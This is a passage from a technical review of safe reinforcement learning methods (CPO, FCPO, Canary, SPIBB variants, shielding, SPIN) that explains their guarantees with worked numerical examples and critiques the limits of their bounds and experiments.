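$K_V$ measures how sharply values can differ between similar descriptions. The real improvement is thus at least the improvement measured in the world model, minus a slack that vanishes as the model's errors go to zero. This is an advance over SPIBB, which needs enough visits to each state-action pair it changes, because the errors here are averages over the situations the current policy meets, and a network can estimate and reduce them. The theorem also assumes that episodes always end, that the encoder stays fixed during the update, that the model's predictions vary smoothly enough, and that $D$ is below $1/\gamma$. It uses the true average errors and does not account for sampling error; a separate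 version in the appendix adds a confidence level.

At $\gamma=0.99$, the condition on $D$ allows no action's probability to grow by more than about 1% in one update. Suppose the largest increase is 0.5%, episodes last 1,000 steps, and the combined model error is 0.001. The slack is then about 299. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the discounted return cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee is again uninformative at plausible values.

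The algorithm also only approximates the theory. It replaces the hard limit on the ratio with PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to move the ratio beyond the clip range but does not prevent it. It subtracts the model's errors from the estimated benefit of each action before clipping, so that clipping also restrains policy changes caused by updates to the encoder. Delgrange and colleagues kept the default settings of CleanRL, a public library of reinforcement learning code. If those include its usual Atari values, a discount of 0.99 and a clip range of 0.1, the algorithm allows the ratio to change by 10% before clipping applies, while the theorem permits a change of only 1%.

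DeepSPI was tested on 57 Atari games, made less predictable by repeating the previous action 30% of the time and randomising the start. It had better aggregate scores than PPO, with or without the same model-learning losses added in the usual way, and its world model predicted transitions more accurately. A variant that trained its policy purely on imagined episodes, which is closer to what the theorem describes, learned sensible behaviour in several games but had a lower median score than the comparison methods. The aggregate results measure scores and model error, not how often an update made the policy worse, so they support DeepSPI as a good learning algorithm more than as a safe one. Each update is also compared only with the previous policy, so a hundred updates that each lose a little within the slack can add up to a large loss against the policy people originally trusted.

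### The environment behind the log

Every offline guarantee described here assumes that the new policy will run in the same environment that produced the log. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires starting conditions, rewards and transitions to stay the same, and that the probabilities are only approximate if they change. They mention that companies commonly retrain advertising policies every day for this reason.

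In the three-action state, SPIBB moved most of its probability to action 2 because that action had 40 visits and an estimated value of 1.4. If the floor has since become wet and action 2 is now worth only 0.4, the new policy gets 0.3 less than the baseline in that state, again regardless of what action 3 is worth. The threshold did not help because it depends on the number of visits, not their age. Importance sampling has the same weakness, since it corrects for differences between policies but not between environments. More old episodes would only tighten the bound around a return that the candidate policy can no longer earn, so a test for a drifting environment has to forecast performance instead of averaging past returns.

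## Keeping a known cost budget while the policy improves

Keeping to a cost budget is hard even when the costs, budget and environment stay the same, because an agent that learns by acting has to improve its policy without exceeding the budget along the way. A common approach penalizes cost and adjusts the penalty until the cost matches the budget.

### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a deduction from reward. For a policy $\pi$ with expected return $J(\pi)$ and expected cost $J_C(\pi)$, the penalised objective is

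$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),$$

where $d$ is the budget and $\lambda\ge 0$ is the Lagrange multiplier. The agent looks for the policy that maximises $L$, while a second process raises $\lambda$ when the policy is over budget and lowers it when the policy is under. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write this second process as

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

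with a learning rate $\alpha$. The system is in equilibrium when the policy is the best one at the current price and its cost equals the budget.

For the delivery robot, plan A earns 10 at cost 8, plan B earns 4 at cost 1, and the budget is 3. If the robot uses A with probability $p$, the objective becomes

$$L=4+2\lambda+p\,(6-7\lambda).$$

The best response is A when $\lambda<6/7$ and B when $\lambda>6/7$. A mixture can be a best response only when $\lambda=6/7$, so the equilibrium is $\lambda=6/7$ and $p=2/7$. The multiplier also equals the reward gained per extra unit of budget, because one more unit would let the robot raise the probability of using A by 1/7 and earn 6/7 more reward.

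When A's cost rises to 15, the bracket becomes $6-14\lambda$ and the equilibrium multiplier halves to 3/7. It falls even though A has become more dangerous, because each unit of budget now allows half as much use of A. An outdated multiplier can therefore be too high after a rise in cost and too low after a fall. If the robot keeps the old multiplier of 6/7 after the rise, it stops choosing A, which is safe but loses 0.86 of return. If A's cost then falls back to 8 while the multiplier is still 3/7, the robot always chooses A and incurs a cost of 8 per episode.

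### Why the multiplier overshoots

Even the right penalty weight does not determine the right policy. At a weight of 6/7, both plans have a penalised value of about 3.14, so "always A" scores as well as the 2/7 mixture.

Suppose the multiplier starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the robot switches fully to the better plan after each update. The multiplier goes 0, 0.5, 1.0, 0.8, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7, 1.2, 1.0, and then repeats from the first 1.0. The robot uses A in two of every seven episodes, so its cost averages out to the budget, but the positive constraint violation grows by 10 every cycle. A learning rate of 0.01 makes the multiplier swing less, but the robot then starts with 18 consecutive episodes of A.

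The problem remains when a neural network changes its policy gradually. The multiplier rises as long as $p$ is above 2/7. Once the multiplier passes 6/7, $p$ starts to fall, but the multiplier keeps rising until $p$ is back at 2/7. At that moment the cost meets the budget, but the multiplier is at its highest, so $p$ keeps falling. The multiplier always lags behind the current cost because it reflects all past costs above the budget.

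Achiam and colleagues tested the multiplier method on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which earned reward for running in a circle wider than its safe area. The method kept roughly to the budget until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept costs within budget in their simpler tasks, but it could also greatly reduce the return. Fixed penalty weights did no better on the ant task. A weight of 1 led to enormous costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

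A proof that the multiplier method converges to a compliant policy therefore doesn't guarantee that safety costs stay within budget during training. The lack of such a guarantee may be acceptable in a simulator, but not when the robot learns in a real corridor.

In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel tried to reduce the lag with a PID controller, a standard control-engineering tool that responds to the current overshoot and its rate of change as well as the accumulated total. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the PID method worked quickly in simple environments but still alternated between meeting and exceeding the budget in harder ones. They attribute this to settings that suit ordinary control systems but over-correct when controlling a neural network that is still learning. On a simulated humanoid with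 a budget of 25, the PID method's mean cost was 36.5.

### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the 2017 algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, removes the lag by calculating the multiplier afresh at every update. It looks for a better policy close to the current one, $\pi_k$, by solving

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\eta .$$

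The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much more return an action brings than the current policy's average in that state, and $A_C$ is the same for cost. The last condition defines the *trust region* by limiting the average difference between the old and new action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to a radius $\eta$.

The averages use states that the old policy visited and actions that the new policy would take, so the agent can estimate them from data it already has. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, though, and this is the source of error. If the solution is exact, the discounted cost of the new policy satisfies

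$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\eta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy in any state. A bound of the same form limits how far the return can fall in one update if the current policy is compliant.

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\eta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_C=0.1$, the bound allows the discounted cost to exceed the budget by up to 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out. Reducing the allowed excess to 1 with the same $\epsilon_C$ would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that, in theory, always stays within the budget if the starting policy does, but its steps would be too small to be useful.

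The working algorithm also departs from the theory in ways the bound does not cover. It replaces the objective and the cost with linear approximations, replaces the divergence with a quadratic one, and estimates everything from a finite sample of episodes. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. If no policy in the trust region satisfies the constraints, the algorithm takes a step chosen only to reduce cost. Achiam and colleagues created a safety margin by increasing the cost at each time step by a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

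In experiments with a point mass, an ant and a simple humanoid, CPO kept cost close to the limit throughout training, and in the two simplest tasks it tracked the limit almost exactly. The multiplier method usually met the limit by the end of training but often exceeded it along the way. Most of the plotted curves show the padded cost, since that is what the algorithm constrained. Without the padding, CPO still nearly met the limit. The experiments therefore always supported CPO much more strongly than its theoretical bound did.

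### What its successors changed

One weakness of CPO is the step that ignores reward whenever the policy is too far over budget. The method of Sun and colleagues, FCPO, uses a penalty that charges only for overshoot. For the delivery robot, the objective would be

$$4+6p-\sigma\max(0,\,7p-2).$$

With any weight $\sigma$ above 6/7, the best choice is exactly $p=2/7$. The penalty weight only has to be large enough, while an ordinary multiplier has to be exactly right, so a weight of 1 would work both before and after A's cost rises. The method can now start from any policy. In the exact version, with a large enough weight, the violation never grows from one update to the next. The practical version approximates the update, and its bound is CPO's bound plus any remaining overshoot.

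FCPO's mean cost was within the budget of 25 in six of eight simulated tasks. In the other two, which had randomly placed obstacles, it was about 30 and 31. In a swimming task, FCPO earned a reward of 147 at a mean cost of 19, while CPO earned 39 at a cost of 27. These figures come from training with one fixed random seed and testing with ten others. The tests also used the most likely action at each step, whereas training had constrained a randomised policy. In one circling task, this change doubled the reward from about 48 to 96. The cost also stayed low, but nothing guarantees that the change will keep it low. The mean cost in that task was 13.7 with a standard deviation of 23, so some trials must have exceeded 25.

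Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, deal with the errors that CPO's bound leaves out. Let $g$ be the expected cost minus the budget, as a function of the policy's parameters. Their algorithm, RSGF-RL, takes the change $\xi$ in the parameters that is closest to the direction of steepest improvement in reward while satisfying

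$$a\,g+\nabla g\cdot\xi+\frac{b}{2}\,\lVert\xi\rVert^2\le 0 ,$$

for positive $a$ and $b$. A policy well under budget has a negative $g$ and can move freely. At the limit, $g=0$, and the step has to reduce the predicted cost by at least the last term, which allows for the curvature that a straight-line approximation misses. They then calculate how many episodes are enough for an update to turn one safe policy into another with any probability the user chooses. The algorithm can reuse episodes from earlier policies, and it converges to a point that satisfies the usual conditions for a local optimum. The probability applies to each update, so at 99.9% the guaranteed figure for 100 updates in a row is about 90%. Mestres and colleagues report better performance than existing methods on a navigation task and on balancing a pole on a cart, which are both small problems.

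All of these methods constrain the average cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the violation rate. It is possible to do this with CPO by giving each episode a cost of 1 if it goes over budget and 0 otherwise. But if only 2% of episodes may go over, almost every episode has a cost of 0 and the agent has little to learn from. Their algorithm, Canary, uses the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the episode cost. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance of exceeding the budget $d$ is at most $\varepsilon$ whenever $\mu$ is below $d$ and

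$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\sigma^2\le(d-\mu)^2 .$$

For $\varepsilon=0.02$, the Cantelli condition requires the budget to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean cost. The condition works for any distribution of costs, but it is conservative. A 2% limit on violations would let the delivery robot use plan A in one episode out of 50, while the Cantelli condition allows about one in 600.

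Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with CPO, using the 0-or-1 cost, and with CVaR-CPO, which constrains the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes. They trained each method 30 times on three tasks: an ant with a limited battery, a point robot avoiding hazards, and a small icy grid. The figures below are averages over the second half of training.

| Task | Method | Violation rate | Runs within the 2% limit | Return |
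|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Ant | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Ant | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Point robot | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| Point robot | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| Point robot | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Icy grid | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| Icy grid | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| Icy grid | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, though CVaR-CPO matched it on the point robot and earned more reward. The formal guarantee contributed less to these results than one might infer from the table. Canary's bound has the same $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator as CPO's, and the experiments did not discount costs, so $\gamma=1$ and the bound is infinite. On the ant and point-robot tasks, no run satisfied the Cantelli condition at the end. Violation rates were still low because the inequality is so conservative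 that nearly satisfying the condition was enough to prevent most violations.

That conservatism is useful because costs can exceed the budget far more often than they would under a normal distribution. On the ant task, the budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost, and one episode in 500 exceeded it, compared with about one in a billion if costs were normally distributed.

### What a known safe policy buys

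Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify any policy as safe without prior assumptions about the environment. An agent that has to stay within budget from its first episode must therefore know something in advance, most simply one policy whose cost is strictly below the budget.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts from such a policy. It estimates the reward and cost of each action in each state, and adds a margin to both that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. This makes the reward estimates optimistic, which encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions, and the cost estimates pessimistic. In each episode, the agent runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within budget. If no policy qualifies at first, the agent runs the known safe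 policy, whose true cost is $c_0$, until the pessimistic estimate of that cost falls below the midpoint of $c_0$ and the budget.

If plan B is the safe policy, the midpoint is 2. Suppose that after some episodes the pessimistic cost estimates are 1.5 for B and 20 for A, which the robot has never tried. The robot can use A with probability $(3-1.5)/(20-1.5)$, or about 8%, and those trials provide data about A. Once the estimates have fallen to 1.1 and 10, the limit is 21%, and it approaches 2/7 as the margins disappear. The robot explores using the part of the budget that the safe policy leaves unused.

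With high probability, no policy that the algorithm runs has an expected cost above the budget, although single episodes can still go over. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term of its regret over $K$ episodes is

$$\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. Earlier algorithms had the same dependence on $K$, but their violations could also grow with $\sqrt K$. The price of removing the violations is a factor of $H/(d-c_0)$. A safe policy that costs 2.9 against a budget of 3 makes this factor 20 times larger than one that costs 1, since it leaves so little room to explore.

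The safety guarantee holds from the first episode, but the reward guarantee is weak in practice. With 25 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a gap of 2, the expression is a million times $\sqrt K$. Regret cannot exceed 20 per episode, so the bound is uninformative until about 2.5 billion episodes have passed.

Sometimes the agent knows that a safe policy with a certain cost exists but doesn't know the policy. Liu and colleagues handle this case with a multiplier method whose budget starts tighter than the real one and loosens to it as learning proceeds. The tighter budget makes the multiplier rise sooner. The total violation then stays below a constant however long training lasts, but in this total, episodes under the budget can offset episodes over it.

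These results apply to small environments with countable states. Vignola and colleagues extend the idea to continuous control, such as driving a car whose response to steering is partly unknown. They assume a rough model of the dynamics with a known limit on its error, and at least one policy that stays under budget by a fixed margin in every environment consistent with the model. Their algorithm draws many random versions of the dynamics and requires the policy to meet a tightened budget in all of them. With enough versions, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics, in which case the real expected cost is also within budget. A further constraint makes the agent explore by requiring each episode to yield enough information. Otherwise, the agent just pursues reward.

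The number of versions the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each variable adds 3 to the exponent in the formula, four variables require about 490,000 versions at 95% confidence, and eight require about 79 billion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, including on a real robot. The theorem doesn't cover these smaller numbers, so the evidence that they are safe comes only from those tests.

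### No worse than the baseline on any signal

When the agent can't experiment, it has to estimate costs from logged data. Satija and colleagues' method, multi-objective SPIBB, combines the two meanings of safety by applying safe policy improvement separately to the reward and to each cost. The user gives each of these signals a weight, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum.

The sum alone would not protect the individual signals. Suppose plan B is the baseline and the user gives reward a weight of 1 and cost a weight of 0.5. Plan A then scores $10-4=6$ and plan B scores $4-0.5=3.5$, so an algorithm that looked only at the sum would switch to A and raise the cost from 1 to 8. Satija and colleagues therefore add a condition for each signal $k$ in every state:

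$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\widehat{A}_k(s,a)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

$\widehat A_k$ is the advantage of an action over the baseline on signal $k$, estimated from the log, with costs counted as negative rewards. The new policy must also satisfy the Soft-SPIBB limit $\epsilon$ on changes to poorly sampled actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy is then at most $\epsilon v_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the baseline on any signal, from any state, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. Adding signals barely increases the error estimates, which grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of signals.

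Satija and colleagues also built a version of the test-before-deployment approach that tests each of $n$ signals separately, with a risk of $\delta/n$ per test. They tried both methods on 100 random $10\times10$ grids, where the agent earned reward for reaching a corner quickly and incurred a cost for every step in a pit. They varied the baseline's quality, the weights and the size of the log (from 10 to 2,000 episodes), and counted a failure whenever the new policy was worse than the baseline on either signal.

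Optimising the weighted sum alone often failed, however large the log. Adding only the per-signal condition reduced failures with large logs, but they remained common with small ones. Both complete methods kept the failure rate below the permitted 10%, and the SPIBB version improved more on the baseline when Satija and colleagues tuned $\epsilon$. At their discount factor of 0.99, $\epsilon=0.1$ gives a slack of ten times $v_{\max}$, which is too large to guarantee anything.

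Multi-objective SPIBB was also applied to sepsis treatment, using intensive-care records of 20,954 patients. One signal was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. The other was a cost of 10 for each treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times in a similar state. The doctors' policy had an estimated survival return of 64.8 and a rare-treatment cost of 13.6. Optimising survival alone raised the return to 97.7 but roughly doubled the cost, to 27.6. Multi-objective SPIBB, also with all the weight on survival, reached a return of only 66.1, at a cost of 13.4. With equal weight on both signals, it reached 86.8 at a cost of 2.5.

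These numbers are estimates from old records, not counts of lives saved, and Satija and colleagues say clearly that the policies are not ready for use. A survival return of 97.7 would mean that about 99% of patients lived, compared with 82% under the doctors. That is more likely to be an estimation error than a medical breakthrough, and a penalty on rare treatments should limit this kind of error. The policies' treatment choices are consistent with this. In 722 of the 750 patient states, doctors usually gave no vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The survival-only policy recommended them in 562 of those states, and the equal-weight SPIBB policy in 93.

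### Shielding a baseline that may be unsafe

The safety of multi-objective SPIBB depends on its baseline, because where data are scarce it largely copies the baseline's actions, including any dangerous ones. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield that removes risky actions from the baseline before improvement starts. The user must specify which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible, but not the transition probabilities.

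The algorithm first uses the log to put an interval around each transition probability. After $N$ visits to a state-action pair, the interval extends on each side of the estimate by

$$w=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the total permitted risk of error divided by the number of transitions. It then assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals and calculates, for each action, the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks the action unless this chance exceeds $1-\theta$. The baseline's probability of taking blocked actions goes in equal parts to the remaining ones. SPIBB then improves on this shielded baseline and never reintroduces a blocked action. With high probability, every action the new policy can take also passes the test in the real environment.

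This guarantee applies to single actions, so a policy made up of permitted actions can still be dangerous. With $\theta=0.2$, the shield permits an action with a 10% risk of disaster if a completely safe route follows it. An agent that takes such an action in ten successive states has a 65% chance of disaster. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that the shield ignores past risk, a choice they made to keep the calculation manageable.

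They tested the shield on four benchmarks with 1,000 runs each: random environments, the Wet Chicken river, a frozen lake with holes, and a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states. The shield helped most when logs were small. With large logs, the shielded and unshielded versions usually converged to similar performance. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size. On the frozen lake, shielded policies from small logs avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

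The theorem probably explains little of the benefit on small logs. For example, an environment with 50 states, 4 actions and 4 possible next states has 800 transitions. At the 90% confidence that Galesloot and colleagues used, three visits give a $w$ of 1.27, so the interval covers every possible probability. Getting $w$ down to 0.05 takes about 1,900 visits to each state-action pair. The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action that passes. If a state has none, the algorithm allows the least risky action and any others close to it, without a guarantee. The shielded methods also had the advantage that the user told them where the hazards were and which transitions were possible. The comparison measures safety only through returns that penalize unsafe states, so a policy with a positive return may still enter them sometimes.

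With the shield in place, SPIBB's guarantee compares the new policy with the shielded baseline. That baseline can have a lower return than the original one, because a blocked action may have brought high reward as well as risk. An owner who wants the new policy to stay within the cost budget and also improve on the original baseline has to check that improvement separately.

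## Testing a policy update against forecast performance

A test on logged data shows how a candidate policy would have compared with the baseline in the past, but the policy will run in the future. Suppose the delivery robot's floor wears smoother every week. Over the last five weeks, a candidate would have earned 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 per round, while the baseline would have earned 6 throughout. The candidate's average of 8 is higher than the baseline's, but a straight line through its five figures predicts 5 for the sixth week, which is less than the baseline earns.

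Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) built a safety test on forecasts of this kind in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*. Their algorithm, SPIN, follows the Seldonian framework by searching for a candidate policy and then testing it on separate data. The test uses the policy's predicted return over the next few episodes, not its average over past ones.

### A promise about a future episode

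Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the environment of episode $i$. After $k$ logged episodes, SPIN aims to return a policy $\pi_{\mathcal D}$ that satisfies, for a chosen number $h$ of episodes ahead,

$$\Pr\big(J_{k+h}(\pi_{\mathcal D})\ge J_{k+h}(\pi_b)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

This is the SPI guarantee with zero slack, applied to a future date. It requires forecasting the baseline's return too, whereas the 2015 test by Thomas and colleagues compared the candidate with a fixed number. The guarantee is still only relative to the baseline, so if the floor becomes so slippery that every policy loses half its return, a new policy can satisfy the formula by doing slightly better than the baseline.

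Logged data cannot support this guarantee if the environment may change in any way. The best policy could become the worst between episodes $k$ and $k+h$, and nothing in the first $k$ episodes would reveal it. An algorithm would have to keep the baseline almost always to be safe in every case.

Researchers usually respond by limiting the speed of change. Suppose that from one episode to the next, the probabilities of the next states after any action change by at most $\epsilon_P$ in total, and the expected reward by at most $\epsilon_R$. Chandak and colleagues prove that the expected return of any policy then moves by at most

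$$L=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\epsilon_R+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

per episode, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. With $\gamma=0.95$, $R_{\max}=1$, $\epsilon_P=0.01$ and unchanged rewards, $L$ is 3.8, although no return can exceed 20. After 11 episodes, the bound allows a policy to go from the best possible return, 20, to the worst, −20.

The paper's example that meets the bound exactly has a discount factor of zero, which removes the transition term, but a case with $\gamma=0.95$ comes close. A robot that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of 20. If each step instead has a 0.5% chance of dropping the robot into a state that earns −1 forever, the probabilities change by 0.01 in total and the return falls to about 16.5. So the bound is large mainly because small changes in the probabilities can greatly reduce the return.

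*Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) gives a newer bound on how much the optimal action values drift, with extra terms for curvature and kinks. In its experiments, the bound exceeded the true drift by only a modest factor. Even a tight bound of this kind can't serve as a forecast, because it limits the size of a change without predicting its direction.

### Assuming a smooth trend

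SPIN therefore makes an assumption about performance directly. For every policy $\pi$, the expected return must follow a curve

$$J_i(\pi)=\phi(i)\,w_\pi ,$$

where $\phi(i)$ is a fixed list of functions of the episode number, such as a constant and a few sine and cosine waves, and $w_\pi$ is a set of unknown weights. Actual environments may scatter around this curve, as long as the scatter averages zero and is independent from one episode to the next. If $\phi$ contains only the constant, the curve is a horizontal line and the assumption reduces to the usual one that nothing changes.

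The forecast concerns only one number per episode, so nobody has to model how thousands of transition probabilities change. Chandak and colleagues argue that many such numbers change gradually, such as the effect of a treatment on a patient or the quality of a robot's controller as its battery ages. They suggest checking this assumption with a goodness-of-fit test, which can detect a poor fit to the past but can't prove that the trend will continue. The list $\phi$ stays the same length however many episodes pass, so the trend must follow some lasting pattern, such as a repeating cycle.

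### From the log to a decision

The algorithm first estimates what a policy would have earned in each past episode. It uses a version of importance sampling that weights each reward by the action probabilities up to that step, ignoring later actions:

$$\hat J_i(\pi)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\prod_{l\le t}\frac{\pi(a_l\mid s_l)}{\beta_i(a_l\mid s_l)} .$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the policy that ran in episode $i$. It must give every action a nonzero probability, so SPIN adds a bonus for randomness when it searches for a candidate. Without the bonus, SPIN could choose a nearly deterministic policy, and the log from that policy would be of little use for evaluating any other.

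SPIN then fits an ordinary least-squares regression of these estimates on time. This step comes from Prognosticator, an algorithm that optimises forecast performance without a safety test (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020, *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*). The forecast is a weighted sum of the past estimates. For a straight line through five weeks, the weights for predicting the sixth are −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A high return in week one lowers the forecast because it makes the decline steeper. These negative weights explain the Prognosticator paper's odd observation that minimising performance on some past episodes can help in the search for a good future policy.

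Forecasting needs more data than averaging. If the five weekly estimates are equally noisy, the variance of the straight-line forecast is 5.5 times that of their average. As the log gets longer, this ratio approaches four, so the forecast needs about four times as many episodes as the average to reach the same precision. A more flexible curve usually needs even more episodes.

The log contains only one history, so SPIN then estimates the forecast's uncertainty with the *wild bootstrap*, which generates alternative histories as follows.

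1. Fit the trend and record the residual of each episode, the gap between its estimated return and the fitted curve.
2. Toss a coin for each episode to decide whether to flip the sign of its residual, and add the result back to the curve.
3. Refit the trend to this artificial history and make a new forecast.
4. Divide the difference between the new forecast and the original one by the new forecast's estimated standard error.

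The experiments used 500 repetitions for each safety test, and the percentiles of the resulting ratios determine the width of the confidence interval. Each residual stays in its own episode, so a noisy episode remains noisy in every artificial history. This matters because the log may come from several policies, and importance sampling is much noisier for some of them than for others. Student's $t$-test would assume that the noise is normally distributed and equally large in every episode.

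SPIN uses the training data to search for the candidate policy with the highest lower bound on its forecast return. On the test data, it computes a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the baseline, each with a $\delta/2$ risk of error. It deploys the candidate only if the candidate's lower bound exceeds the baseline's upper bound, and otherwise runs the baseline again. This rule is cautious because it compares two separate bounds. Under the smooth-trend assumption, the difference between the two policies' returns also follows a smooth trend, so a single interval for that difference would be enough and would often be narrower.

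### Limits of the proof

The theorem about these intervals is asymptotic. The probability that an interval contains the true future performance approaches the stated level as the number of episodes grows without limit. The proof requires independent episodes, a smooth trend and a $\phi$ made of sine and cosine waves. The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes are enough, so it guarantees nothing for a log of any particular size.

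SPIN also reuses its test data. Each safety test should have fresh data, but discarding old episodes would make the intervals much wider. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that reuse introduces a subtle error, but argue from their experiments that it can be negligible compared with the error of assuming that nothing changes. Deployment also makes later episodes depend on earlier ones, because earlier results determine which policy collects the later data.

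Even exact intervals would cover only one update at a time, so the risk adds up over a series of updates, as it does with the 2015 test. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, limit the expected number of harmful updates over a whole sequence. They use records of earlier training runs to estimate the risk of each possible switch, then choose the update dates in advance. If the expected number of harmful updates is at most 0.05, the chance of one or more is at most 5%. In their analysis, stricter limits delay updates fairly little, since dividing the limit by ten adds a roughly fixed amount to the wait between updates.

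*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold simultaneously at every look at the data, so an owner could test as often as they like without using up the permitted risk. But the sequences estimate a fixed policy value, and Zhou and colleagues assume an unchanging population, so neither method extends SPIN's guarantee to a series of updates in a drifting environment.

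### The experiments

The recommender experiment simulates a user whose interest in each product follows a seasonal cycle. The baseline is a good policy for the starting conditions. A speed of 0 means no drift, and speeds 1 to 3 mean increasingly fast cycles. Chandak and colleagues ran each method with 1,000 random choices of its other settings and ten trials per choice, so the results don't depend on expert tuning. In the table, a violation means running a policy worse than the baseline, and the target violation rate is at most 5%.

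| Method | Improvement over baseline at speeds 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | Violations at speeds 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN, half the data for testing | 0.62 / 0.28 / 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.0% / 4.7% / 6.4% / 6.6% |
| SPIN, three quarters for testing | 0.48 / 0.29 / 0.21 / 0.19 | 0.0% / 4.6% / 6.5% / 7.0% |
| SPIN, one quarter for testing | 0.56 / 0.22 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.0% / 3.6% / 5.1% / 5.4% |
| Test that assumes no drift | 0.85 / 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.0% / 19.8% / 15.3% / 11.9% |
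| Forecast without a safety test | 0.73 / 0.22 / 0.16 / 0.19 | 9.4% / 37.6% / 40.2% / 38.6% |

With an even split at speed 1, SPIN cut violations to about a quarter of those under the test that assumes no drift, and to an eighth of those without a test. It also earned more than either. If nothing changes, the test that assumes no drift is just as safe and improves more, because it doesn't use data to estimate a trend.

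SPIN's rate in one setting was 7.0%, which is above the target and unlikely to be due to chance, since each figure comes from 10,000 runs. A variant that searched for the highest forecast rather than the highest lower bound reached 7.1%. The paper's pseudocode gives each bound a risk of only $\delta/4$. If the experiments followed it, the nominal risk was 2.5%, and the gap between theory and practice was wider than it appears in the table. The trend model may explain part of the gap, since many runs used too few waves to fit the true trend exactly.

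The other experiment used an open-source version of a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Each episode is one day for a simulated patient, and the policy sets two numbers in a standard formula for insulin doses before meals. The patient's insulin sensitivity and other body parameters oscillate between two known configurations. The simulator is non-linear, so the performance trend need not match any curve SPIN can fit. SPIN still kept violations near 5%. The test that assumes no drift was often unsafe, but its average improvement was similar to SPIN's because its better policies offset its harmful ones.

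The diabetes violation rates are less precise than the recommender ones because the true performance of each policy was unknown. Chandak and colleagues instead compared the average return of all the replacement policies running in an episode with the baseline's average. This comparison can miss a harmful replacement if the others do well. Both experiments also used cyclical changes, which suit a model made of waves better than steady wear would.

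### Why slow drift can be more dangerous

The test that assumes no drift failed most often at the slowest non-zero drift speed. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast drift makes past returns vary more, so the confidence intervals widen and fewer candidates pass. The algorithm then keeps the baseline more often, which is safe by definition. The table is consistent with this explanation because the improvement also shrinks as drift speed rises.

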